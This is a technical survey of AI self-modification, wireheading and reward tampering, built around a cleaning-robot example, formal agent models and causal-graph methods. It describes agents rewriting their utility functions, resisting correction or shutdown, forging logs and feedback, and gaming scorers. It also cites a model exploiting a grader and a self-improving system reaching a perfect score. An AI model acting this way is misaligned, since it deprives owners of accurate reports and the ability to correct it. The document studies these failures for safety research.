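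$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have after that step. The other two use their current function, as in current-reward optimisation. E is an expected value. The subscript "ig" means that the agent calculates it as if its present policy will choose every later action, regardless of any rewriting. The subscript "re" means that the agent correctly assumes the policy in place at each step will choose that step's action.

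Suppose the cleaning robot sweeps every day, its present function scores each day of sweeping at 0.8, and γ is 0.9. A constant daily score of c is then worth c/(1 − 0.9), or 10c, in total. The robot can install a function that gives every history the maximum score of 1. Suppose that if it did, it would still sweep today but then stop, and that the present function scores a day without sweeping at 0.1.

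| Agent | Function that scores a future day | Policy it expects to follow | Value of keeping the old function | Value of installing the new one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one in place after that day's action | The present one | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | The present one | Whichever is in place by then | 8 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7 |

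The hedonistic robot installs the new function, the ignorant robot is indifferent, and the realistic robot refuses. All three would actually get 1.7 after the change, as measured by the present function.

Theorem 14 generalises the first row by showing that no policy has a higher hedonistic value than one that always installs the always-maximal function. The same holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its later policies. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit, instead of a move, a command that sets its utility function to "return 1". After that it only has to make sure that nobody restores the old function. In the worst case it cares only about its own survival and might be hard to stop. In milder cases it doesn't care whether anyone switches it off.

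### Why indifference is dangerous

Theorem 15 shows that two plans have the same ignorant value if they involve the same actions in the world and differ only in the successor they install. An ignorant agent therefore has no reason to seek or avoid a bad rewrite.

An "ignorant" agent may know all about self-modification, so the name is slightly misleading. Suppose a robot can reach the kitchen by two equally long corridors, and a magnet in one of them would scramble its weights. Even if the robot has an excellent model of magnets, it may pick either corridor, because it values both routes as if it will still be following its present policy when it arrives.

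In the formal model, the agent can combine any action with any rewrite, so a harmful rewrite never comes with an advantage, but in a real building it can. If the corridor with the magnet is a few seconds shorter, the ignorant robot will prefer it every time, because it counts the seconds saved but not the damage to its weights.

The agent that ignored changes to its goal on the rocks-and-diamonds grid had this kind of value function. The same indifference was useful there because it let the user correct the agent's reward function.

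### What Theorem 16 guarantees

Realistic agents are the subject of Theorem 16. Let π_1 be the original policy, chosen to be the best by the realistic value function, and π_t the policy that the agent has given itself by step t. After any history h that the agent actually reaches,

$$Q_1^{\text{realistic}}\big(h,\, \pi_t(h)\big) = Q_1^{\text{realistic}}\big(h,\, \pi_1(h)\big)$$

The agent's next action is as good, by the original utility function, as the one the original policy would have taken, no matter how many times the agent has rewritten itself. It may still change its code, for example to run faster, but not in ways that lower its expected performance.

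The proof is by induction. Suppose the current version acts as well as the original would. If it installed a successor that would act worse after some possible observation, that plan would be worth less than the same plan with the original policy installed, because the agent's beliefs give every possible observation some probability. A version that acts optimally wouldn't choose the worse plan, so the successor also acts as well as the original, and the same argument applies to each later successor.

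Everitt and colleagues regard this as an improvement on an earlier result of Hibbard's, which showed only that at least one best policy does not modify itself. Theorem 16 covers every best policy, however the agent chooses between equally good options.

The guarantee holds only for histories that the agent's own choices lead to. A successor could contain nonsensical instructions for situations that should never arise, since they would not lower the agent's expected utility. This is harmless unless something else puts the agent in such a situation, as an environment that can forge memories might. Everitt and colleagues do not model outside interference with the agent.

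The theorem also assumes modification independence, which means that the agent's observations and utility may depend on what it has done in the world, but not on which policies or utility functions it has installed along the way. The assumption is attractive partly because designers don't have to write penalties for self-modification into the utility function, where it might be hard to forbid harmful changes and still allow useful ones. Like the earlier assumption that a reward function is private, this assumption fails if others can read the agent's code and respond to it.

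Perfect rationality also matters. If each version made a small mistake in choosing its successor and each rewrite kept only 99% of the previous version's performance, about 37% of the original performance would remain after a hundred rewrites. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows which of its actions would modify it, and they consider having the agent learn this an important next step.

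Even where the guarantee holds, the original utility function may not be what the designers want. A realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns about people's values, it will have an incentive to turn itself into an agent that has stopped learning. It may also remove any random exploration its designers built in, because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

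Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* had earlier concluded that wireheading remained an unsolved problem for rational self-improving machines above a certain level of ability, although many people disagreed. Theorem 16 addresses only part of that concern. The realistic chess player won't replace its utility function, but it might still alter the chessboard program to receive high rewards without winning. Everitt and colleagues use "wireheading" only for this kind of interference.

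### Code that the environment can read

*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) models an agent that can modify its own code, in an environment that can read that code but not change it. Orseau and Ring use this model to pose the Simpleton Gambit, in which the agent can get an extremely high reward, more than it could earn in any other way, if it turns itself into a "simpleton" that can only ever take one default action.

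According to *Simpleton Gambit*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, a utility maximiser would accept the gambit's offer. The entry adds that an agent that wrongly believes it has received such an offer would end up with very little, since it could no longer correct its mistake.

Suppose the owner credibly promises to scrub the floors by hand every day if the robot replaces its program with one that does nothing. A realistic robot would accept. Its present function values clean floors, and the owner scrubs better than the robot sweeps, so accepting is the right choice by that function. This gambit doesn't contradict Theorem 16, because the theorem assumes modification independence and here the reward depends on the code. Judging a rewrite by the present function protects the agent's goal, but not necessarily its intelligence.

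When the environment can read an agent's code, no reward-seeking agent can do as well as every other agent in every environment. Orseau and Ring point out that for any such agent, some environment always gives it a reward of 0 and gives all other agents a reward of 1.

### Code that the environment can write

Ring and Orseau go further in their work on the delusion box by letting the environment rewrite the agent. At each step, the agent also proposes a new version of itself, and the environment determines which version runs next.

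For comparison, they define a survival agent, which scores 1 whenever its code is identical to the original and 0 otherwise. They argue that in some environments this agent will stop exploring. In one possible world, a certain action deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. Once the agent considers this world probable enough, it never tries that action again, so it won't find out if the action later becomes harmless.

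The survival agent cares about the text of its program, so it would refuse a faster program that behaves in exactly the same way. A realistic agent could accept the faster program, because it cares about what its program leads to.

The survival agent helps explain why a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box may care only about survival. In Ring and Orseau's special case, the environment can replace the agent only with a simpleton, an agent that sets the delusion box to show a reward of 0. The intact agent sets the box to show 1, so the reward is 1 exactly when the agent's code is intact, which is the survival agent's utility function. Ring and Orseau expect reward-seeking agents in the real world to behave the same way "under reasonable circumstances".

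That equivalence depends on what the simpleton does with the box. If it left the box showing 1, the reward would continue and the agent would have no reason to resist being replaced. The details of the replacement may therefore help explain why Everitt and colleagues allow for both dangerous and harmless outcomes after an agent gives itself a perfect score.

Agents that blind themselves with the box face a harder choice. A goal-seeking agent might make itself safe before using the box, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. Or it might pursue its goal without the box, if that isn't too dangerous. A prediction-seeking agent needs information to stay alive, but it risks making a wrong prediction whenever it observes a complicated world.

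The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, because a simpleton can't plan experiments. But it doesn't value intact code for its own sake, so it isn't just a survival agent. It still investigates the world, although the threat of death makes it more timid.

### Who judges the edit, and when?

Self-modification makes the label "changing the measurer" harder to apply. Suppose the robot plans to overwrite the file containing its reward function on Monday evening. Before the edit, the file is an object within its reach, like a vase. The old function scores the plan to change the file, and the old policy carries it out. On Tuesday, the file's new contents do the scoring. Similarly, when the robot edits its weights, it acts on them as an object, and the new weights then determine how it acts.

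"The measurer changed" is ambiguous in the same way as "the mayor changed", which can mean that one person became different or that another person took office. The old reward function is still the same rule and gives every floor the same score as before, but it is no longer used to score the robot.

Suppose the old function deducts a point for every patch of dirt, and the new one deducts a point for every object left on the floor. If the robot keeps the old function, the floor will have four objects and no dirt by Sunday. If it installs the new one, the floor will have nine patches of dirt and no objects by then.

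| What the robot did on Monday | Sunday's score by the old function | Sunday's score by the new function |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the old function | 0 | −4 |
| Installed the new function | −9 | 0 |

The edit lost nine points under the old function and gained four under the new one, and both calculations are correct. It was a repair if the owner had wanted a tidy floor all along, because the new function then matches the intended one, but it was damage if the owner cares about dirt.

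In the earlier notation, a score has the form R(S_t; Θ_s), where t is the time of the state and s is the time of the reward function used to score it. A claim that an edit "raised the reward" is incomplete without a value for s.

The label needs a time for the same reason. Saying that the robot changed the measurer on Monday means that it changed which rule would score it after Monday. The robot still uses the old function to evaluate Monday's options. Under that function, the rewrite is one more event in the world, and it matters because of what the robot will do to the floor afterwards. In Theorem 16, the latest version is likewise judged by the first version's utility function, however many rewrites there have been.

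#### One set of weights, several descriptions

An edit to a neural network's weights can be especially hard to label, because the same numbers may encode the policy, the beliefs and anything that resembles a goal. Labelling is harder still because, as Everitt and colleagues show, any policy π is optimal for some utility function in the ordinary setting without self-modification, however foolish the policy looks. That function gives 1 if the latest action is the one π would choose, and 0 otherwise.

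If someone overwrites the robot's weights so that it avoids the kitchen, an observer could say that it still wants clean floors but now has a bad policy, or that it now has the goal of avoiding the kitchen and pursues it perfectly. Both descriptions fit, so observers can't tell from the robot's behaviour whether the edit changed its policy or its goal.

A change in the weights may not count as self-modification, depending on how a policy is defined. Everitt and colleagues define it as a rule that maps the whole history to an action. A program that learns by Q-learning follows one such rule throughout, because the rule includes the learning. Its policy therefore stays the same even as the numbers it stores change. If the policy is instead defined as the current weights, changing them gives the program a new policy.

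### An agent that is only bits on a tape

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring remove the remaining protections in two steps. They first put the agent's code and memory in the environment but keep an unlimited computer outside it to run the code. The agent proposes its next program, and the environment returns the program the agent will actually have. This agent can predict, for example, that people will upgrade it. AIXI can't represent that possibility, and the Gödel machine can only if it has a special procedure for outsiders to submit new code.

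In the second step, the outside computer disappears and the environment itself computes the agent. Orseau and Ring picture the environment as a machine that works on several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine reads and writes that tape in the same way as the others. The agent's value is

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

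Here π_t is the entire content of the agent's tape at step t, including its program and its memory. The environment ρ gives the probability of each possible content given the earlier contents, γ_t is the weight of step t, and u scores the sequence of contents so far.

Unlike AIXI's formula, this one has no separate symbols for actions, observations or rewards, and no maximum over future choices. The only choice is at the start, when programmers pick the initial program with the highest value among those up to some maximum length. After that, the environment computes everything the agent does. Orseau and Ring accept that only the process that writes the initial program exercises "genuine choice", and add that the programmers are part of the environment too.

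#### Where is the utility function?

One of their examples is a grid of cells like the Game of Life, in which simple rules turn cells on and off at every step. The utility is 1 while a particular pattern, the agent's "heart", survives, and 0 afterwards. Small moving patterns called gliders can drift in from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial program is the arrangement of cells whose heart survives longest on average, and it may have to learn about gliders and avoid them.

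The utility function is part of the definition of V, but Orseau and Ring note that the best agent need not contain a representation of it. An arrangement of cells might protect its heart very well without storing a description of hearts. The function belongs to whoever ranks the possible programs, which for a real system would be the designers. Their brains and documents are elsewhere in the same environment.

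The agent can't edit u in this model, because u isn't on the tape. If the agent carries a program that scores its plans, that program is part of the tape. When the agent overwrites it, the content π_t changes, and u scores the result like any other change to the world.

The formula doesn't designate one stretch of tape as the camera's picture and another as the reward program, and the labels "measurement" and "measurer" become useful again only if someone does. The agent's boundary is also unclear. Orseau and Ring expect the line between agent and environment to blur quickly once the two interact, and in the grid, the heart may drift away from the cells where it started. They suggest treating π_t as a window onto whichever part of the environment the utility function uses.

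#### Proofs about one's successors

An agent that predicts the effects of its actions must predict a world that includes the agent's own calculations. Orseau and Ring rank complete programs by how well they perform and don't prescribe how a program should make such predictions. The best program therefore handles self-reference to whatever extent improves its performance.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, examine how such a program could reason. Their agent approves a rewrite only if it finds a suitable proof about the result. If its rules for trusting its successors are too permissive, it may put off a task forever. Suppose a robot has to start the dishwasher once, on any evening it likes. Tonight's version proves that tomorrow's version will make sure the job gets done, so it waits, and every later version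 does the same. If the rules are too strict, the agent can't approve even an obviously good rewrite, because it can't prove that its successor's reasoning is sound.

#### Does the model assume too little?

Wyeth and Hutter agree that the tape model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions. The formula can assign a value to any string of bits, and whether the best string resembles an agent depends entirely on ρ and u. With the heart as the goal, a thick wall might score higher than a clever program. Orseau and Ring say that we greatly lack insight into ρ, which for a real agent stands for the universe.

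### Joint AIXI and its relatives

Wyeth and Hutter prefer to study a smaller change to AIXI. Ordinary AIXI has hypotheses about how the environment responds to actions, but none about where the actions come from. Their "joint AIXI" uses a single set of hypotheses to predict the whole history, including its own actions. Each action it takes is therefore evidence for the hypotheses that gave that action a high probability, and they gain weight before the environment responds, much as in evidential decision theory.

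Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that joint AIXI would fail. Wyeth and Hutter test it on an environment that returns the agent's action as its reward, so playing 1 earns 1 and playing 0 earns 0. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of this rule. However long the history, there are later steps at which the probability it gives to the correct reward is below 1 by more than some fixed amount.

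The probabilities in joint AIXI's predictions can add up to less than 1, because some of its hypotheses allow the history to stop. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that if the designer rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, the probability joint AIXI gives to the correct next observation approaches 1 in any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. They doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

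Neither result shows whether joint AIXI would behave well. The sequences in the negative result are a worst case that no computer program could generate, and joint AIXI's own policy might never produce one. The positive result covers long-run prediction but not how quickly the agent learns. The model is also only partly embedded, because the environment still can't overwrite the agent's policy.

Reflective AIXI is one of two related designs that give the agent a better model of itself. It expands the agent's set of hypotheses to include programs that can consult a "reflective oracle", a device that answers questions about programs that use the same oracle. The agent is then no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so it can learn about a world that contains agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because a computer can approximate a suitable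 oracle better and better over time.

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* as an alternative to AIXI's exhaustive search through future plans. Self-AIXI predicts its later actions from its beliefs about its own policy and chooses the action that looks best given that prediction, so it plans only one step ahead. Unlike joint AIXI, it treats the agent and the environment as independent, so it learns nothing extra about the world from its own actions.

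Reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter say it isn't clear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement, in which each version of an agent builds a better one. Much of the practical appeal of a rewrite is that the new version runs faster or uses less memory, and an agent with unlimited computing power would benefit from neither.

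## How to decide what an edit changes

On Orseau and Ring's tape, the words "measurement" and "measurer" don't apply until someone decides which stretch holds the picture and which holds the reward program. Four lines of research suggest how to decide. Majha and colleagues look at which part of the system an action reaches, and Everitt and colleagues look at what the designer intended. The other two come from work on what makes something an agent, so they have to be adapted somewhat. One holds that the answer depends on where an observer draws the agent's boundary. The other treats the rules inside a system as variables that an experimenter can change.

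### Which part does the action reach?

Majha and colleagues start from AIXI and move its parts into the environment a few at a time. Their most exposed agent gets its reward in three steps:

$$o_t \sim O_t(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad b_t = B_t(\cdot \mid ao_{1:t}), \qquad r_t = R_t(b_t)$$

One function maps the state of the world s to an observation o, a second maps the history of actions and observations ao to a belief b, and a third maps the belief to a reward r. The agent can interfere with any of these three functions or any of their three outputs, which makes six targets.

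| Target | What the agent does to it | Did they simulate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal, r | Replaces the incoming number with the maximum | Yes |
| Reward function, R | Makes every state earn the maximum | Yes |
| Observation signal, o | Replaces whatever arrives with the most rewarding observation | Yes |
| Observation function, O | Makes every state produce that observation | Yes |
| Belief, b | Overwrites it with the most rewarding belief | No |
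| Belief update, B | Makes all evidence support that belief | No |

The simulations use AIXIjs, a program that runs an approximation of AIXI on small grids, here between 7 and 20 squares wide. Each grid had a dispenser that gave a reward with a fixed probability when the agent stepped on it. The agent knew the layout but not where the dispenser was, and it lost a little reward for moving and more for bumping into walls. One tile was blue, and in a demonstration that came with AIXIjs, stepping on it set every later reward to the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely, about 10¹⁶. Majha and colleagues added three versions, in which the tile changed the reward function, the observation signal or the observation function. The agent headed for the blue tile in all three.

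Someone who saw only the agent's moves would have trouble telling the four demonstrations apart, because they differ in the code behind the tile. An observer needs a diagram of the system as well as a record of the agent's behaviour to tell which part the agent changed.

Majha and colleagues call an agent dualistic if no arrow runs from its action to anything except the state of the world, and partially embedded otherwise. For an environment q, let Π_D(q) be the set of policies for the dualistic agent and Π_P(q) the set for the partially embedded one. The partially embedded agent is "wirehead-vulnerable" if

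$$\Pi_D(q) \neq \Pi_P(q)$$

in every environment except "simple" ones, where one of the two sets already contains every possible policy. It is "strongly" vulnerable if the sets have no policy in common. The first kind of agent may sometimes wirehead and the second always does, but Majha and colleagues don't know a reliable way to tell which kind a given agent is.

These definitions classify agents, but a simpler rule applies to a single edit. The agent is wireheading if and only if it acts on a node other than the state.

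Majha and colleagues admit that this rule also classifies repairs as wireheading. Suppose a brown smear on the cleaning robot's lens looks like a patch of dirt in every picture, so the robot loses a point each time. Wiping the lens would count as wireheading because it acts on the robot's observation function. They find it hard to imagine an agent repairing a faulty reward function without a person's help, since the faulty function gives it no reason to. But an agent could well improve its own observations to pursue its goals. Allowing such repairs lets the agent improve itself further but makes it less predictable.

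They don't discuss a second gap. In their equations, the next reward function depends on the state of the world as well as on the agent's action. If the robot talks a visitor into retyping its reward program, the robot has acted only on the state, and the state has changed the program, so the rule, taken literally, doesn't make the robot responsible for the change. The same problem arises for any embedded agent, because even an ordinary write command reaches a disk through wires that are part of the world.

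### What did the designer intend?

Everitt and colleagues define tampering in terms of the designer's intentions, which lets them exclude repairs. An agent tampers with its reward function only if it breaks one of the user's conditions, which are formally a set of permitted state-action pairs. It tampers with a sensor only if it moves the readings outside their intended range. Wiping a dirty lens brings the readings back into that range, so it isn't tampering.

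To decide what an edit changes, someone has to specify which part of the state is the reward function and state the conditions, because a standard decision model includes neither. For example, without its captions, the rocks-and-diamonds grid is a puzzle in which two switches affect the score, and an agent that flips a switch and pushes everything into the goal area has solved it. Nobody would object to this, even though the states, actions and rewards are the same as in the tampering example.

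The forum post *Defining AI wireheading* reaches a similar conclusion by considering what the AI's owner wants. If an AI is competing in a game and its owner only wants a high score, it is doing what the owner wants when it takes control of the scoring. The same behaviour would be wireheading if the score were supposed to measure something else.

One weakness is that designers often leave their conditions unstated. An owner who never imagined a persuasive robot would not have forbidden it from recruiting visitors, but would surely object afterwards. People can also disagree about the conditions, for example when a manufacturer permits an update that the owner doesn't want.

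Intention also shows whether an edit is improper, which is a slightly different question from what the edit changes. Lowering the penalty for dirt is maintenance if the owner does it and tampering if the robot does it without permission, but in both cases the same number changes and the same program then scores the floor differently. To apply the rule at all, someone must already have identified the reward function.

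### Where does the agent end?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we can say whether a system is an agent only after choosing a "reference frame". They take agency to require four properties, each of which depends on a prior choice.

An agent needs a boundary, but when a person pokes around with a stick, the stick could reasonably count as part of the person or of the surroundings. An agent must also be the source of its own actions, and whether it is depends on which causal variables an observer uses. It needs a goal, but even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have that as its goal. An agent must also adapt. A fixed rule that maps inputs to outputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if the rule itself has to change.

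The boundary matters most for labelling edits. Let the robot choose its action with the rule π(o, m), where o is what it sees and m is its memory file. If the boundary encloses only the program, the file is an input, and editing it changes what the agent reads. If the boundary also encloses the file, the agent is the combined rule

$$\pi_m(o) = \pi(o, m)$$

and replacing m with m′ gives it a different policy. So the same edit changes the measurement in the first frame and the measurer in the second.

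Neural networks have the same ambiguity. Abel and colleagues cite work by Nan Jiang, who noted that the agent could include every layer of a network or only the last few. Overwriting a number in the first layer changes the agent's policy if that layer is part of the agent. If the agent includes only the last few layers, its policy stays the same and the edit changes its input.

The roles of agent and environment can be swapped. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a function that takes a history ending in an observation and returns probabilities for the next action. An environment takes a history ending in an action and returns probabilities for the next observation. Swapping the labels "action" and "observation" therefore turns every agent into an environment and vice versa.

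They use this symmetry to prove that an agent's "plasticity", which is how much its observations can influence its actions, equals its environment's "empowerment", which is how much the environment can influence what the agent does. If the robot's memory file counts as an observation, the robot's openness to influence through forged notes and the forger's power over the robot are part of the same quantity. The symmetry holds because the definition mentions only inputs and outputs, not goals or designers, so it doesn't make a kitchen much like a robot in other respects.

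#### Relative or arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame "arbitrary", but once someone has chosen a frame, what an edit changes is a matter of fact. Speed works the same way. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving relative to the track. Anyone may choose either reference point, but the passenger's speed relative to that point is then a fact. Similarly, once someone has said that the file is outside the robot, forging a note changes the robot's input.

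Some facts also stay the same in any frame that can describe them. Wherever the boundary is drawn, the file contains a false line, the robot skipped the kitchen, and the floor is dirty.

Some frames also suit a purpose better than others. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Abel and colleagues suggest that people might choose the frame that predicts or explains a system best, but they leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. Their argument is philosophical, and they have not yet defined frames formally. An agent's owner usually wants to keep control, which is a reason to choose a frame that places the reward program and the log outside the agent, so that changing them counts as interference.

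The owner should fix the boundary between the robot and the world before the robot starts work. If someone can choose the boundary afterwards, they can make almost any edit look innocent. For example, a robot that rewrote its reward program could describe this as changing its mind.

### Which rule changed?

A causal diagram contains variables and rules for how some variables determine others. An intervention sets a variable to a new value. Mateusz points out in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* that, strictly speaking, intervening on a diagram's variables can't change the diagram. If an action seems to have broken one of the diagram's rules, that rule must have depended on something the diagram left out.

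The diagram action → floor → picture → score, with a fixed rule for scoring pictures, can't represent a robot that rewrites the scoring program. To include the rewrite, the modeller has to make the program a variable.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes "mechanised" graphs, in which every rule has its own node. Each ordinary, or "object-level", variable has exactly one mechanism variable, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on the object-level variables leading into it.

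Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

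and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. If someone changes q to 0.1, these figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. The graph therefore has an arrow from the mechanism for the cheese to the mouse's decision rule. It also has one from the mechanism for the ice, because a low enough p would make the mouse switch too.

An edit changes a mechanism only if the mouse has a chance to learn about it. An experimenter who moves the cheese in every round changes a mechanism, because the mouse can adapt, but one who interferes in a single round, after the mouse has formed a habit, changes only an object-level variable.

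Kenton and colleagues call a system an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They identify an agent's goals by cutting causal links and checking whether the agent would still adapt. In their example, a mouse moves over ice to get cheese. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, so its position is only a means. It would still respond to the cheese even if the cheese affected nothing else, so the cheese is the goal. They prove that this procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under five assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change.

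An ordinary thermostat fails the test because it won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room. The system made up of the thermostat and its designers passes, because the designers would have built the thermostat differently. Similarly, a trained policy with frozen weights usually isn't an agent by this definition, but the training process that produced it is.

#### Drawing a rewrite

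In a mechanised graph, mechanisms can affect each other and their own object-level variables, but no arrow may run from an object-level variable to a mechanism. The algorithm that Kenton and colleagues use to discover these graphs returns an error if it finds such an arrow. A robot rewriting its scoring program therefore can't be drawn as an arrow from its action to the scoring mechanism.

The modeller therefore has to make the program's settings, θ, an object-level variable that the robot's action can affect, much as Everitt and colleagues do. The score is then R(o, θ), a function of both the picture and the settings, and the new mechanism is how the computer combines them. If the robot can also tamper with the computer, the computer has to become an object-level variable too. The modeller can stop only at rules the robot can't change, which in the worst case are the laws of physics.

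On the redrawn graph, the picture and the settings are both inputs to the score. We can tell a changed measurement from a changed measurer by checking which response has changed. If the robot tapes over the lens, the picture stops responding to dirt, but the score still depends on the picture in the same way. If the robot rewrites the settings, the picture still responds to dirt, but the same picture can now get a different score.

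The owner can check whether a suspicious edit rewrote the scoring program by saving a few pictures and scoring them before and after the edit. If a picture's score changes, the scoring has changed. Everitt and colleagues note that a reward function takes a string of bits as its input, so anyone can query it at will. The relation between the floor and the picture is harder to query because its input is a state of the world, and nobody can recreate a past state of the kitchen.

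This check also helps with METR's example in which o3 submitted an object that counted as equal to anything. Earlier answers would still get the same scores, so the trick was in the submitted object and not in the scoring program.

Changing a mechanism can also reveal why a robot makes an edit. Suppose that brown smears on the lens look like dirt, while white smears hide real dirt. Wiping off either kind is a proper repair, but a robot that wipes off only the brown smears will get too high a score. The owner could change the scoring so that dirt earns points, let the robot learn about the change, and watch which smears it wipes off. If it now wipes off the white smears and leaves the brown ones, it has been cleaning its lens for the sake of the score.

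#### Limits of the method

The results depend on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues show that if a graph omits an agent's real goal, their method labels the variables leading into it as goals instead. For example, if the robot's score were missing from the graph, the method would label the picture as the robot's goal. *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI* (2022) adds that existing causal frameworks don't specify which physical changes count as interventions.

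Mechanised graphs also expose a weakness in ordinary causal influence diagrams. An earlier paper proposed rewarding a content recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of real clicks. On the diagram, the recommender had no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that developers usually train such models on past clicks. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the predictions would change, and so would the recommender's policy. In that sense the recommender is influencing people in a goal-directed way. They conclude that incentive analysis on ordinary diagrams is reliable only if no mechanism, apart from the agents' decision rules, depends on another mechanism. The cleaning robot's reward model breaks this condition because it learns from how the owner rates things, so the absence of a path on the robot's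 diagram is weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

Critics have questioned whether mechanisms are real enough to be used this way. The forum post *discovering agents* objects that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can intervene on it and it can be observed only through its object-level variable. This objection is weaker for a reward program in a file, which an owner can open and edit, than for whatever serves as a goal inside a neural network. In a comment on zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), which presents the paper, Ryan Carey writes that the definition works well when variables are "neatly divided into object-level and mechanism nodes". An editable reward program doesn't fit neatly into either category.

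### Five edits compared

Suppose the cleaning robot makes five edits. It writes "kitchen: done" on a list it shares with its owner, although the kitchen is dirty. It wipes a brown smear off its lens. It sets the penalty for each patch of dirt to zero, changes a stored "bad" rating to "good", and overwrites its policy weights so that it avoids the kitchen.

| Edit | Causal structure | Intention | Frame | Mechanisms |
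|---|---|---|---|---|
| False line in the shared list | Not wireheading, because the list has no node and counts as part of the state | Tampering if the owner rates the robot by the list | Changes the agent if the list is inside the boundary, and its input if not | The entry changes, but robot and owner respond to entries as before |
| Smear wiped off the lens | Wireheading | Not tampering | Self-repair if the camera is inside the boundary | The picture responds to the floor more accurately |
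| Penalty set to zero | Wireheading | Tampering, unless the owner wanted it | Self-modification if the reward program is inside the boundary | The score stops responding to dirt in the picture |
| "Bad" changed to "good" | Not wireheading, because feedback has no node | Tampering | Changes the environment, unless the training process counts as part of the agent | The record changes now, and the score's response to pictures changes after retraining |
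| Policy weights overwritten | Not wireheading, because the policy has no node | Not reward tampering | Changes the agent, or only its input if the boundary excludes the edited layers | The robot's actions respond differently to pictures |

The causal-structure rule does worst because it forbids wiping a lens but allows forging feedback. A modeller could add a node for the feedback, which Majha and colleagues left out because they assume no person is involved after the start. But the rule would then also forbid a robot from correcting a typing error in the ratings.

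The intention rule classifies the first four edits sensibly. It doesn't apply to the fifth, because Everitt and colleagues define tampering only for the process that produces the reward. Under their definition, a robot that can no longer enter the kitchen may be useless without having tampered with anything.

The last column translates most easily into the labels "measurement" and "measurer". The false line changes the measurement. The edited penalty and weights change the measurer, which includes the rule that turns readings into choices. The forged rating changes the measurement and then the measurer. The wiped lens doesn't quite fit any label, because changing the measurement means making a reading stop tracking the floor, whereas this edit makes it track the floor better.

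No single column is enough to decide what an edit changes. It helps to define the boundary and the variables first, then find out which response changed, and then ask whether anyone had permitted it. Someone also has to check who reads the edited file, because the false line affects the owner's rating only if the owner reads the list. For the edited penalty, anyone who claims that the score went up has to state which version of the reward function computed it.

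### Which type of Goodhart's law?

Demski and Garrabrant left open whether wireheading belongs to one of the four Goodhart types. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* makes the case for causal Goodhart. Let U\* be the true objective and U the proxy. In normal use U\* affects U, as when a clean floor leads to a high score. An agent tampers when it finds another cause of U, called W, that has nothing to do with the true objective:

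$$U^* \rightarrow U \leftarrow W$$

W can be the settings of the reward function, the feedback data, the settings of the sensors or the state of a shutdown button. This covers the third and fourth edits in the table. The post classifies side effects and loopholes as extremal Goodhart instead, because in those cases the designer's stated objective is itself a poor guide in unusual situations. Tampering exploits differences between that objective and the code that implements it.

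*Goodhart Taxonomy* offers a test for the causal type, which is whether the problem goes away when someone picks a case with a high proxy value instead of acting to raise the proxy. A robot that zeroes its own penalty seems to fit this type, but the same problem looks extremal from the side of an engineer who selected the robot's program. Suppose the engineer tries a thousand control programs and keeps the one with the highest score, which happens to zero the penalty. The problem is still there, even though the engineer only picked a program. The Darwin Gödel Machine's node 114 reached its perfect score through a similar selection process.

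One reason to classify wireheading as adversarial Goodhart is that the robot and its owner have different goals. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* tentatively defines wireheading as adversarial Goodhart in which the agent has so much influence over the reporting that deceiving its principal is easier than achieving the goal. The post compares this with executives at the mortgage company Fannie Mae, who inflated reported earnings because their bonuses depended on them, and raises the question of whether the two cases belong in the same category. It also criticizes "adversarial" as an extremely broad category.

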